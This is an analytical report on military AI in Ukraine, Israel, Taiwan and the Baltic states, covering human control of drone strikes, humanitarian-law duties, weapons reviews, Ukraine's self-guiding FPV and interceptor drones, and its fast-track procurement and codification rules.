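# AI safety and military AI in states under threat of invasion: Ukraine, Israel, Taiwan and the Baltic states

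## Four kinds of threat and the question they raise

Military artificial intelligence is software that helps armed forces find and strike targets, steer vehicles, sort intelligence or plan operations. Many states are adopting it, but Ukraine, Israel, Taiwan and the three Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) are doing so under pressure that most governments do not face, because each has either been attacked on its own territory in recent years or is preparing for an attack. That pressure might lead them to field weapons before testing them properly or to oppose international limits on such weapons, though it might also have much less effect.

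Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale invasion by Russia's much larger army since February 2022. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews, many of them with Ukrainian officers and drone makers. The interviewees kept returning to the aim of replacing soldiers in direct combat with machines. CSIS calls this an "existential necessity" because Russia, with more people, can sustain heavier losses.

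Taiwan is preparing for a possible invasion by the People's Republic of China, which claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. In Articles of War's *Taiwan Statehood (or not) and its Ramification for Armed Conflict* (2024), four academics write that an invasion is possibly a matter of when and how, and no longer of whether, but they give no probability. Taiwan has had time to prepare, but it cannot learn what works from a war of its own.

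Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania border Russia (Lithuania through the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad), and Moscow ruled all three until 1991. They joined NATO and the European Union in 2004, so an attack on any of them would trigger NATO's commitment to collective defence, and EU law governs much of what they may do with civilian AI.

Israel fits the group least well. Hamas and allied groups attacked it on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, and Israel has since fought in Gaza, in Lebanon and against Iran. But it is far stronger than the forces it fights in Gaza, and it is also an occupying power. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that its continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory is unlawful, a conclusion Israel rejects. A critic can fairly object that Israel does not face invasion in the way Ukraine does, and this affects how to read the Israeli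 evidence. If Israel has loosened its safeguards, the reason could be fear or the freedom of action that comes with military superiority. The same questions apply to Israel as to the other five states.

### Two meanings of AI safety

People use "AI safety" for two aims, and a state can take one seriously while neglecting the other. The general aim is to prevent harm from any AI system, such as a program that unfairly rejects job applicants or an advanced model that its developers can no longer control. Civilian AI laws address such harms but often exclude the armed forces. The military aim is to make military AI reliable, controllable and lawful to use.

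US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, shows some of what safety means in the military sense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department must test such weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or seek further input from an operator. If machine learning later changes how a system operates, the system must be tested again. These rules don't make the weapon harmless, since a drone that reliably kills the soldier its operator picked out meets the standard.

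### From finding a target to striking it

An attack usually involves several steps. Sensors collect images and signals; an analyst notices an object, identifies it and tracks it; a commander decides whether to attack, and with what; the weapon travels to the target and hits it; and someone assesses the damage. AI can be used at any of these steps. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) distinguishes systems that support a human decision from systems that make and carry out decisions themselves, while admitting that the division is crude. Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used to recommend targets in Gaza, are decision-support systems because they analyse data and give suggestions to a person, who decides.

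The usual terms for human control of weapons describe a person's position relative to the "loop" of selecting and striking targets. One example is a small attack drone used against an armoured vehicle parked at the edge of a village.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike before it happens. For example, a drone pilot watches the video, concludes that a shape under the trees is an enemy vehicle, and marks it. Onboard software may then steer the drone through the last part of its flight, which is called terminal guidance. Ukraine uses it because jamming (radio interference) often cuts the link between pilot and drone near the target. Because a person chose the target, the US directive classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, together with older "fire and forget" missiles.

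With a human on the loop, the same drone searches the area, recognises the vehicle and begins its attack without waiting for approval. The pilot sees this on a screen and can call it off. If the pilot is too tired or busy to notice, the strike goes ahead, whereas with a human in the loop it would not.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. For example, a commander might send a drone over a stretch of countryside with software that attacks armoured vehicles, and nobody looks at each vehicle before the drone hits it. People still decide where and when to send the drone and what sort of object it should attack. US policy relies on such decisions. It does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, does not mean manual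 control of the weapon.

Jamming blurs the lines between these categories. On-the-loop supervision needs a working radio link. Once the enemy cuts it, the pilot can neither see nor stop the attack, and the drone in effect becomes an autonomous weapon unless its designers programmed it to abort the attack when it loses contact. Where jamming is heavy, a weapon designed for on-the-loop supervision may in practice operate without it.

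States also disagree on the terms. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a UN expert group, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, lists Ukraine's Saker Scout drone and Israel's Harpy among autonomous weapons. CSIS, whose evidence runs to about the end of 2024, found that full autonomy had not yet reached the Ukrainian battlefield. It also found that Ukraine had no legal definition of the term and that Ukrainians often called anything unmanned "autonomous". A press report that an army has used an autonomous weapon therefore establishes little unless we also know what a person approved and when.

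Even with a person in the loop, human judgment may add little. Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. The evidence for this bias in targeting is thinner than the frequency of the warning suggests. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports an experiment he ran with two colleagues, in which participants were more willing to approve strikes recommended by human intelligence officers than by a decision-support system. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. This is one study, and Shereshevsky acknowledges that participants in an experiment are not officers in a war.

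He worries more about volume. The law permits but does not require armies to attack lawful targets, and in the past they left many alone because they could not find them all. In his illustration, human analysts might identify a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty in a day, or more than 18,000 in a year. Even if every one of those strikes were lawful, the destruction would be far greater.

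### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all these systems and binds the defending side equally. Taiwan's defence ministry teaches this to mobilisation staff. In *武裝衝突法簡介* ("Introduction to the Law of Armed Conflict"), the military lawyer Colonel 呂 (2025) tells them that the same standard holds once fighting begins, whoever struck first and for whatever reason.

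Three duties matter most for targeting, and all three apply to the vehicle at the edge of the village. Distinction requires the attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former, so it must not strike if the shape under the trees is a tractor. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Expected harm to a family in the house next door is more likely to be excessive if the vehicle is a broken-down truck than if it is an air-defence launcher. Precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, for instance by looking again, waiting, choosing a smaller warhead or giving a warning.

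Soldiers can get these rules wrong even when no software is involved. Taiwan has printed the rules on a pocket card for its troops. *Taiwan's New Rules of Engagement* (Articles of War, 2024), in which three legal scholars translate the card, notes that its line on proportionality, read literally, refers to damage from "an attack against civilians", which the law never allows.

What counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances, so the law already makes some allowance for a state under attack. A crew with thirty seconds before a missile lands cannot check as much as a planner with a week. Human Rights Watch argues that this allowance does not excuse an army that creates its own time pressure by adopting a system that works faster than its staff can verify. For threatened states, much depends on whether the enemy imposed the time pressure, as when a drone approaches a Ukrainian air-defence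 crew, or the army created it by deciding to approve many more strikes per day.

To meet any of the three duties, an attacker must be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do. A weapons review is meant to check this before the weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state need not set up a standing committee, and Buchan notes that even a commander in the field could carry out a review. But commanders in the field seldom have the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, and even its developers cannot always explain its behaviour. Compliance is also poor. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but in a 2019 count that Buchan cites, fewer than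 twenty states were known to review new weapons.

Four of the six states are parties to the protocol. The Dutch Treaty Database, in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, records that Ukraine, then still a Soviet republic, ratified it in 1990, and that Latvia acceded in 1991, Estonia in 1993 and Lithuania in 2000. Russia and China are also parties, but Israel and Taiwan are not.

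The rules on targeting still bind Israel and Taiwan, even though they are outside the Protocol. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that the rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. An article in JUSTICE (2026), a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, describes Israel as following the customary rules that the Protocol reflects, with military lawyers advising officers as they prepare attacks. Taiwan faces a different problem, because China would call a war over the island an internal conflict. Most of the law is now the same for internal and international wars, but the academics in Articles of War point out that prisoner-of-war status is an exception, so captured Taiwanese soldiers might not receive it.

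Staying outside the treaty makes a real difference for weapons review, because lawyers dispute whether Article 36 has become customary law. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that the article does not bind it, but praised reviews as the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful weapons. Buchan counts Israel among the few non-parties that conduct them. Yet the same issue of JUSTICE contains the statement that the United States, "unlike Israel", has adopted review procedures without joining the treaty. The two accounts, both from 2026, contradict each other.

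### The crowding-out claim and where to check it

Crowding out is the claim that the threat of invasion makes a state drop or weaken safety measures it would otherwise adopt. The reasoning is that testing, legal review and human approval take time, and delay harms a state that may lose territory next month more than a state at peace.

There are also reasons to doubt it. A drone that misses or hits its own side is both ineffective and unsafe, so soldiers at the front want some of the same things as safety engineers. Threatened states also depend on foreign goodwill. 呂 warns the class that Taiwan could lose international support by breaking the law of war, and adds that obeying it saves ammunition.

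The "would otherwise adopt" part of the claim is hard to prove, because nobody can observe a Ukraine at peace. Haste alone proves little, since Human Rights Watch finds that adoption is moving faster than testing among militaries generally, including those of states that no neighbour threatens. United States rules also allow for haste, letting the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior review of autonomous weapons in case of "urgent military need". Showing crowding out requires evidence that the threat made the difference, such as a rule that a government suspended when war came, a reason that officials gave at the time, or a contrast with a similar state that is not under threat.

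Such signs can be found in four kinds of source. The first is written rules, meaning laws, military directives and review procedures, along with the exceptions governments have made to them. These come first because they are the easiest to read, though they are also the easiest to ignore. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026) observes that 196 states have joined the Geneva Conventions, and that armed conflicts nonetheless killed more than 100,000 civilians in eighteen months.

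Battlefield practice is therefore a separate test, covering who approves a strike, how long that person has to decide, and how much a system was tested before soldiers used it. The evidence is uneven because armies keep most of this secret and manufacturers have a commercial reason to promote their systems.

Civilian AI law shows whether the pressure spreads beyond weapons. Rules about hiring software or chatbots barely affect the front line, so if a government shelves one in the name of defence, the threat is influencing policy well outside the military. Parliaments also shelve such laws for ordinary reasons, such as industry lobbying, so the timing and the stated reasons matter.

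In diplomacy, the signs are votes, negotiating positions and decisions to join or leave treaties. Most of this test can't be applied to Taiwan, which lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971. The others have to be compared with states that aren't under threat of invasion, because powerful states are often reluctant to accept new rules too. When the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in November 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia kept them from agreeing to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

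## Ukraine's drones that guide themselves to the target

The most common weapon on the Ukrainian front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries explosives. Its pilot flies it into the target using live video from a camera on its nose. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, according to CSIS. Front-line operators told CSIS that cheap ones succeed in only about 10 to 15 per cent of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 per cent. Ukrainian engineers have tried to raise these success rates with software that takes over the steering at the end of the flight, mainly because jamming is worst then.

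### Why the link fails near the target

An FPV drone needs two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video coming back. Hills and buildings can block both, especially when the drone drops low to attack. Russian units also place portable jammers around valuable equipment. CSIS estimates that these jammers reach roughly 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones.

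A small jammer can overpower the pilot's transmitter because it is much closer to the drone. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 5 kilometres from its pilot and 250 metres from a jammer that transmits on the same frequency with the same power. The pilot is twenty times farther away, so the drone receives the jammer's signal 400 times as strongly. The jammer's advantage grows as the drone approaches the target.

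A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 250 metres in nine seconds. If it keeps going straight, it may still hit a parked vehicle as long as the wind doesn't push it aside, but a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour will have moved 100 metres. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, so even a working link can be too slow for hitting the truck. To hit it reliably, the drone must detect the truck and steer toward it without help.

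Some FPV drones avoid radio jamming by using a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of onboard guidance. Arab News' *The age of robotic warfare has arrived* puts their reach at up to 30 kilometres from the front line. The cable keeps a person in control until impact, which is a safety advantage over onboard guidance. But the drone has to carry the cable and pull it past trees and buildings, and someone still has to fly it.

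The shortage of pilots is a second reason for automating. Russia's drone unit Rubicon hunts them, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Drones that are easier to fly let an army replace lost pilots faster. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in between half an hour and a day. This shortens flight training, but new operators still have to learn which targets the law allows.

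### How the drone locks on and steers

CSIS outlines how VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, works. The pilot must enter a code before the mission to activate the targeting function, so a captured drone is less useful to the enemy. The pilot then flies the drone manually to the target area, while the screen shows signal strength and interference. If the drone encounters jamming on the way, a "cruise control" mode holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through. Near the target, the pilot finds a vehicle on the video feed and switches on the lock, after which the drone steers itself. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course, for instance toward thinner armour.

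The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a small module for about $50 to $100 that uses a camera and a computer to guide a drone to its target. When its staff demonstrated the module to CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck. One algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame while another controlled the flight, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline as the view changed.

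Terminal guidance of this kind can follow the patch of the image that the pilot marked without identifying the object in it. Automatic target recognition, a separate function, uses a neural network trained on many labelled pictures to scan the video for anything that resembles a known class of object, such as a tank or a howitzer, then labels and tracks it. The pilot may see the label and decide whether to attack. CSIS found that by the end of 2024 the typical distance at which such software recognised targets had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions.

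That extra distance lets a pilot lock on before the drone reaches the jammer, but it also means more time passes between the pilot's decision and the strike. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from a kilometre away takes 36 seconds to reach its target. If the link fails early in that time and a family then walks up to the target vehicle, the pilot may not see them and cannot call off the attack.

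Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, which matters most to the long-range drones that Ukraine sends against refineries and airfields inside Russia. These drones must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Onboard software locates the drone by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, and a route can have more than 1,000 waypoints. But CSIS found that the final approach of the Lyutyi, one of the most successful of these drones, was mainly manual. Its operators receive a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, so people have studied the target at length before take-off.

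### How it goes wrong

Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys. If the pilot mistakes a decoy for a real target, terminal guidance will fly the drone into it accurately, because the software only follows the target it was given. Recognition software can sometimes spot a fake that a tired person would miss, but CSIS also lists decoys and camouflage among the main things that confuse it. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the images from its ordinary and infrared cameras, and crowded urban scenes can mislead even good software and well-trained operators.

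Engineers respond by collecting new footage and retraining the software. The defence ministry's Avengers team, which builds AI for analysing drone video, keeps a separate set of test images that includes tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, so that developers can measure false alarms before soldiers encounter them. Because the enemy keeps changing its disguises, a model that passed last month's test may do worse this month. Each retraining also changes the model slightly, so it needs checking again.

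Correctly recognising an object does not settle the harder problem of whether it is lawful to attack it. The ZIR system, another Ukrainian guidance kit, can identify infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. Recognising these vehicles is useful to an army because soldiers at the front often travel in them. But the label "minivan" is the same whether the passengers are soldiers or a family leaving the village. A person watching the video may not know who the passengers are either, but can wait, look at what they are carrying or ask another unit.

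Manufacturers' figures also need some caution. CSIS was told that VGI-9 can strike targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, and ZIR at up to 64. *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, an undated Euromaidan Press article, reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. These claims could both be true, since products differ and improve quickly, but a company's stated maximum speed is weak evidence of how a drone performs in battlefield conditions such as mud and jamming.

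### What the hit rates mean

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The number of drones needed for 100 hits is 100 divided by the success rate. The table also gives a rough cost, based on The Cipher Brief's figure of $400 for the cheapest attack drones and The Fourth Law's price range for its module.

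| Final approach | Hit rate | Drones for 100 hits | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, typical | 10–20% | 500–1,000 | $200,000–400,000 |
| Pilot, highly skilled | 30–50% | 200–333 | $80,000–133,000 |
| Onboard guidance | 70–80% | 125–143 | $56,000–72,000 |

On these numbers, the module saves several times its cost compared with a typical pilot, and even compared with most skilled pilots. CSIS also heard that one or two guided drones now do what eight or nine used to. This fits the estimate, because eight or nine drones per target corresponds to a hit rate of 11 to 13 per cent.

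CSIS summarises the improvement as "three to four times", which is right only if the starting rate is 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, it would be seven or eight times. More importantly, the figures come from interviews. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the systems. Nobody reports a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Pilots may use the lock mostly on large vehicles in clear view, which would make it look more effective than it is. "Hit" is also used loosely, since operators expect the drone to land within a reasonable distance of the aiming point, not necessarily on a tank's weak spot.

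Even if the true gain is only half as large, it would be enough to explain why Ukraine wants the technology. The hit rate measures whether the drone reached the object it was locked on to, not whether that object was a lawful target, which matters most for safety. Nearby civilians would benefit if fewer drones lost control and crashed somewhere unintended. But an army that keeps launching 1,000 drones will make 700 or 800 successful attacks instead of 100 or 200, so any mistakes in choosing targets will also do more damage.

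### The test near Chasiv Yar

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer described an attack in which no person chose the target. The developer said it happened during a test about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut.

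The developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten quadcopters flew to a chosen area and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode". They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Onboard software searched for targets and attacked them. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and one truck.

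If his account is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons in the strict sense, and they killed people. Humans apparently chose only the area and the time.

The only evidence for the test is the word of Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone maker Aero Center. Other reports soon repeated the story, including Tyson's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), but they add no second witness. Kokhanovskyy claims first-hand knowledge of the test, though his company took no part in it, according to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. He also has a commercial interest in the reputation of Ukrainian drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its official position, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), is that it fields no system able to select and attack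 targets without human involvement. The story is still plausible, because the parts existed by 2024 and a small trial would not contradict CSIS's finding that the army was not using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield at that time. But a trial of ten drones is very weak evidence of what ordinary units do.

The reported result, about three targets for ten drones, was also poor compared with the rates that CSIS gives for terminal guidance, though there may have been few targets in the area.

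Attacking "everything" in a stretch of ground near the front is a legal problem even if a commander is confident that only Russian soldiers remain there, because the law forbids attacking anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Soldiers in Ukraine do surrender to drones. The CSIS study describes a captured Russian who saw only drones until he gave himself up. A pilot watching video can notice raised hands, but a drone that attacks every person it detects will also attack those who are surrendering, unless its designers have built it to recognise surrender. Nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account indicates that they had done so.

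Strikes are also difficult to check afterwards, because a drone that sends no video leaves no recording of what it saw before it struck. Small Wars Journal points out that investigators may find neither footage nor operator logs, which makes a violation harder to prove and easier to deny. The inspection flight at Chasiv Yar could show who was dead, but not what they had been doing a few seconds before the strike.

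### Drones that shoot down drones

Ukraine also automates its defence against Russian drones, which even critics of autonomous weapons have less reason to oppose. According to The Cipher Brief, the Octopus interceptor can detect and destroy an incoming drone in mid-air without a person approving each interception. Crews set the rules of engagement beforehand and supervise, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. This seems to conflict with the defence ministry's rule that a person must verify targets in the final stage of interception. The designers may have built in more autonomy than crews are allowed to use.

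Interceptor drones have become an important part of air defence. In 2026 UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, reported that they accounted for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills and had success rates "as high as 95%" when assisted by AI. The 95 per cent figure is evidently a best case.

The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, waiting for a person to approve every shot may lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire immediately. It offers no casualty figures, but the reasoning is sound if drones arrive faster than operators can respond. United States policy similarly allows human-supervised systems to defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

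The duties of international humanitarian law are also easier to meet when the target is an attack drone in the air. The drone has nobody on board, so the interceptor does not have to distinguish soldiers from civilians or recognise a surrender. Proportionality still matters, because wreckage or a stray interceptor can fall on a house, but the defender has to weigh that risk against the damage the Russian drone would do if it got through. The law on precautions also makes allowance for the time pressure the attacker imposes.

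Recognition is also easier, because the sky contains fewer kinds of object than a village street. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, detects low-flying threats by their sound and can tell a helicopter from a cruise missile or a petrol-engined drone. CSIS reports that 1.6 per cent of Zvook's detections are false alarms, and that its developers need about a week of recordings to teach it a new type. An interceptor that misidentifies its target could still kill a friendly helicopter crew or be wasted on one of the Ukrainian reconnaissance drones that share the airspace.

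The legal arguments above depend on what the system is allowed to attack. The Fourth Law has described plans for sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, watch the sky and take off by themselves to meet incoming FPV drones. Much of the technology for spotting, tracking and reaching an object would also work against a soldier crossing a field, where those arguments no longer apply. A rule that permits automatic interception therefore has to limit what kinds of target the system may attack, as well as how autonomous it may be. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that still needs a person at the last step, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June. By that account, his defensive system keeps more human control than the attack he described at Chasiv Yar.

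### What units used in autumn 2026

Few Ukrainian drones had onboard guidance in 2024, when the army began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of that year's production. By August 2026 units were using more than 70 AI and machine-vision systems to hit targets, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Сили оборони вже мають понад 70 систем з АІ і компʼютерним зором*. *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* ("AI has begun to control drones on the battlefield") (For-UA, 2026) reported that soldiers could choose from 46 such products on Brave1 Market, the state's online marketplace for military equipment. The ministry aims to put machine vision on every drone at the front, so many evidently still lack it.

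Ukraine also claims that strikes using AI increased tenfold in 2026. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence is changing modern war and speeding up drones"), a summary of Financial Times reporting, gives this figure without a starting number. The figure also doesn't distinguish drones that only stay locked on a target from those that find their own.

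Those two uses leave different decisions to people. In the simpler one, the pilot finds a target and locks on, or the software finds it and the pilot accepts. An interviewee in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator") said enthusiastically that you might not even see the target while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and guides the drone in. On that account, the pilot may still have to press the button, but is relying more on the software's label than on their own view of the vehicle, and so is poorly placed to question the software's choice.

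In the other use, the operator decides earlier, by setting the parameters before launch. InternetUA describes drones of this kind that can recognise dozens of categories of military object and help to find and classify targets. It is unclear from this description whether the drone then waits for approval or strikes at once, as an autonomous weapon would, and this may vary between products.

The Bumblebee drone shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a person chooses the target. It comes from Swift Beat, a company belonging to former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses it. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") reports that the drone's AI picks out a particular target, locks on and guides the drone to the strike, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. "Without a pilot"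 could mean that the drone steers itself after a person has chosen the target, which is ordinary terminal guidance, or that no person chooses the target at all.

Most other reporting supports the more modest reading. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS or a constant link") concluded that AI could help with navigation, recognition and course corrections but could not yet fully replace the operator. The weapons expert McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, found that both armies had deployed semi-autonomous drones but that fully autonomous ones did not yet dominate the battlefield. She considers hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years. The Cipher Brief likewise describes full autonomy as rare. The best-supported conclusion is that a person still selects or confirms the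 target in most strikes, though some systems can strike without that person if commanders allow it.

Russia is also moving towards drones that guide themselves to the target. On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua reports that analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen its target itself with an AI system. Wreckage is better evidence than a developer's recollection, although investigators can more easily establish what software a drone carried than why it picked a particular building. If the finding is right, the drone used the same kind of software that Ukraine is developing for its own drones.

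In late October, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI might be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027. Such forecasts have tended to be premature. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, titled its survey of both sides' efforts *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The systems have spread considerably since then, so the warning deserves more weight than it would have a year earlier.

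### From single drones to swarms

Both sides also hope to build swarms. CSIS uses the word for drones that communicate with each other, make decisions and adjust their actions together, though it often means any large group of drones. If one drone finds an air-defence launcher, for example, others might change course to attack it from several directions while the rest keep searching. By the end of 2024, Ukraine had tried this only in small experiments. Some reports call the ten drones at Chasiv Yar a swarm, but the published accounts don't show that they coordinated, and each may have been hunting for targets on its own.

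Jamming can disrupt swarms as well as piloted drones, because drones that cooperate have to exchange information, usually by radio. If they lose those links, each drone acts only on what its own camera sees. The swarm's designers have to decide whether the drones should then continue, return or land.

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief and now its ambassador in London, expects large AI-powered swarms in the near future. Human approval would be much harder to maintain with swarms than with single drones. If one operator supervises 50 drones and each proposes a target within the same minute, the operator has 1.2 seconds per target, which is enough to press a button but not to look for a child beside a truck. An army could slow the drones down, assign more people or let each person approve a group of targets at once. The last option loses the least speed, but people would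 then make the real decision earlier, when they set the area and the kinds of object to attack.

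## How Ukraine tests, buys and oversees military AI

Checks before a drone reaches a unit matter more when its operator can correct less in flight. Ukraine has made this checking stage very short. One example is an interceptor drone from the Ukrainian company MaXon Systems, which hunts Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that the interceptor shot down a Shahed during a combat trial in the Kharkiv region.

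The operator selects a target on a screen with one click. Software then flies the interceptor to the area, where onboard AI recognises the Shahed and steers into it. UNITED24 Media adds that the operator can cancel the attack at any time. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in June 2026 that the system automates 95 per cent of the process. Whatever the basis for that figure, a person still chooses the target, and that step matters most in law.

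### From prototype to combat trial

MaXon had support from Brave1, a state platform that the Ministry of Digital Transformation launched in 2023 to connect inventors with soldiers and investors. As CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* explains, a project must fit one of 12 priorities set by the army's general staff and pass a review by defence experts. Its makers can then get military advice, chances to test and a grant of up to 8 million hryvnias (about $194,000). By September 2024 Brave1 had awarded 299 grants worth $6.5 million in total, an average of under $22,000. MaXon also raised private investment, and Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* puts the time from prototype to combat at less than a year.

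The experts' review is the first check, and CSIS's description suggests that it concerns military value. The company then tests its product on its own or at a military training ground. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Only five documents* warns that using a training ground may take longer, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to test alone.

A trial with a combat unit is more realistic than either, but none of the published steps requires a lawyer to examine the system first. This matters little for MaXon's drone, because its targets carry no people. But a drone that attacks ground vehicles can be tested the same way, and its first combat trial may also be its first flight over a road with civilian traffic.

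Some software reached the army without even these steps. A volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, began building the battlefield-management system Delta in 2016, and the defence ministry took it over only in 2023. Other volunteers created Kropyva, an artillery program that 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian artillery units have adopted. CSIS reasonably counts both as successes. Bureaucracy and corruption undermined Dzvin, the official rival to Delta, and few units ever used it. Still, soldiers relied for years on software that the ministry had not approved.

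### Ten days of paperwork

A new weapon then goes through codification, the procedure that approves it for military use and gives it a NATO code. In November 2023 the government cut the time for admitting new models to 20 days, and in May 2024 the ministry cut codification to 10 days. The 10 days cover only the review of a complete file, not development, testing or purchase. CSIS reports a target of about 45 days for the whole process of introducing new equipment, down from more than two years. The timetable may differ for drones and tactical jammers because they also fall under a special wartime resolution, which the government amended in December 2024.

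According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of military equipment samples*, the manufacturer submits a description, a test programme, a test report, draft specifications and details of its design documents. A military representative checks the technical papers, and a commission compares the test results with the performance the manufacturer declared.

This is a real check, but it covers only what the manufacturer chose to declare. A company that claims its drone can hit a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour has to prove it. But the company does not have to measure how often its software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, unless the ministry's templates for drones require more than the declared claims.

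None of the listed steps is a legal review of the weapon, although Article 36 requires Ukraine to do one and codification would be a natural stage for it. Ministry lawyers may review some weapons separately, but there is no public evidence that they do.

The ministry said it sped up the procedure because the army has needed weapons since the invasion. That reason is some evidence of crowding out. But the ministry describes the change as cutting duplicate paperwork, and there is no sign that the old procedure included a legal review that the new one dropped. Similar caution applies to the ministry's decision in July 2025 to exempt single-use and small drones from the flight rules for state aircraft (Shevko, 2025, *Ukraine scraps outdated drone rules to meet battlefield needs*). Those rules made little sense for a quadcopter that flies once, and dropping them did not change which targets a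 crew may attack.

The ministry's Defence Procurement Agency buys weapons centrally, and in December 2026 it announced an academy for manufacturers, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Launches Defence Procurement Academy for Weapons Manufacturers* (2026). Units can also exchange electronic points for drones on a marketplace inside Delta, according to The Insider's *General AI*.

Once a system is in use, company engineers work in repair vans and workshops near the fighting or inside military units, where they can watch their products perform and talk to the soldiers. They have little time because Russian forces may now adapt to a Ukrainian innovation in two or three days, down from a month or more, according to executives who spoke to CSIS.

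The ministry requires new tests when a manufacturer improves a product's performance or changes its operating conditions. The manufacturer can run these tests at its own site with a commission it appoints, and a military representative approves the result. Corrections that do not affect performance need no test. These rules suit hardware with drawings and parts lists. The published procedure has no step for retraining a recognition model, although retraining can change which objects a drone attacks without changing any parts. The US directive requires a new test in such a case.

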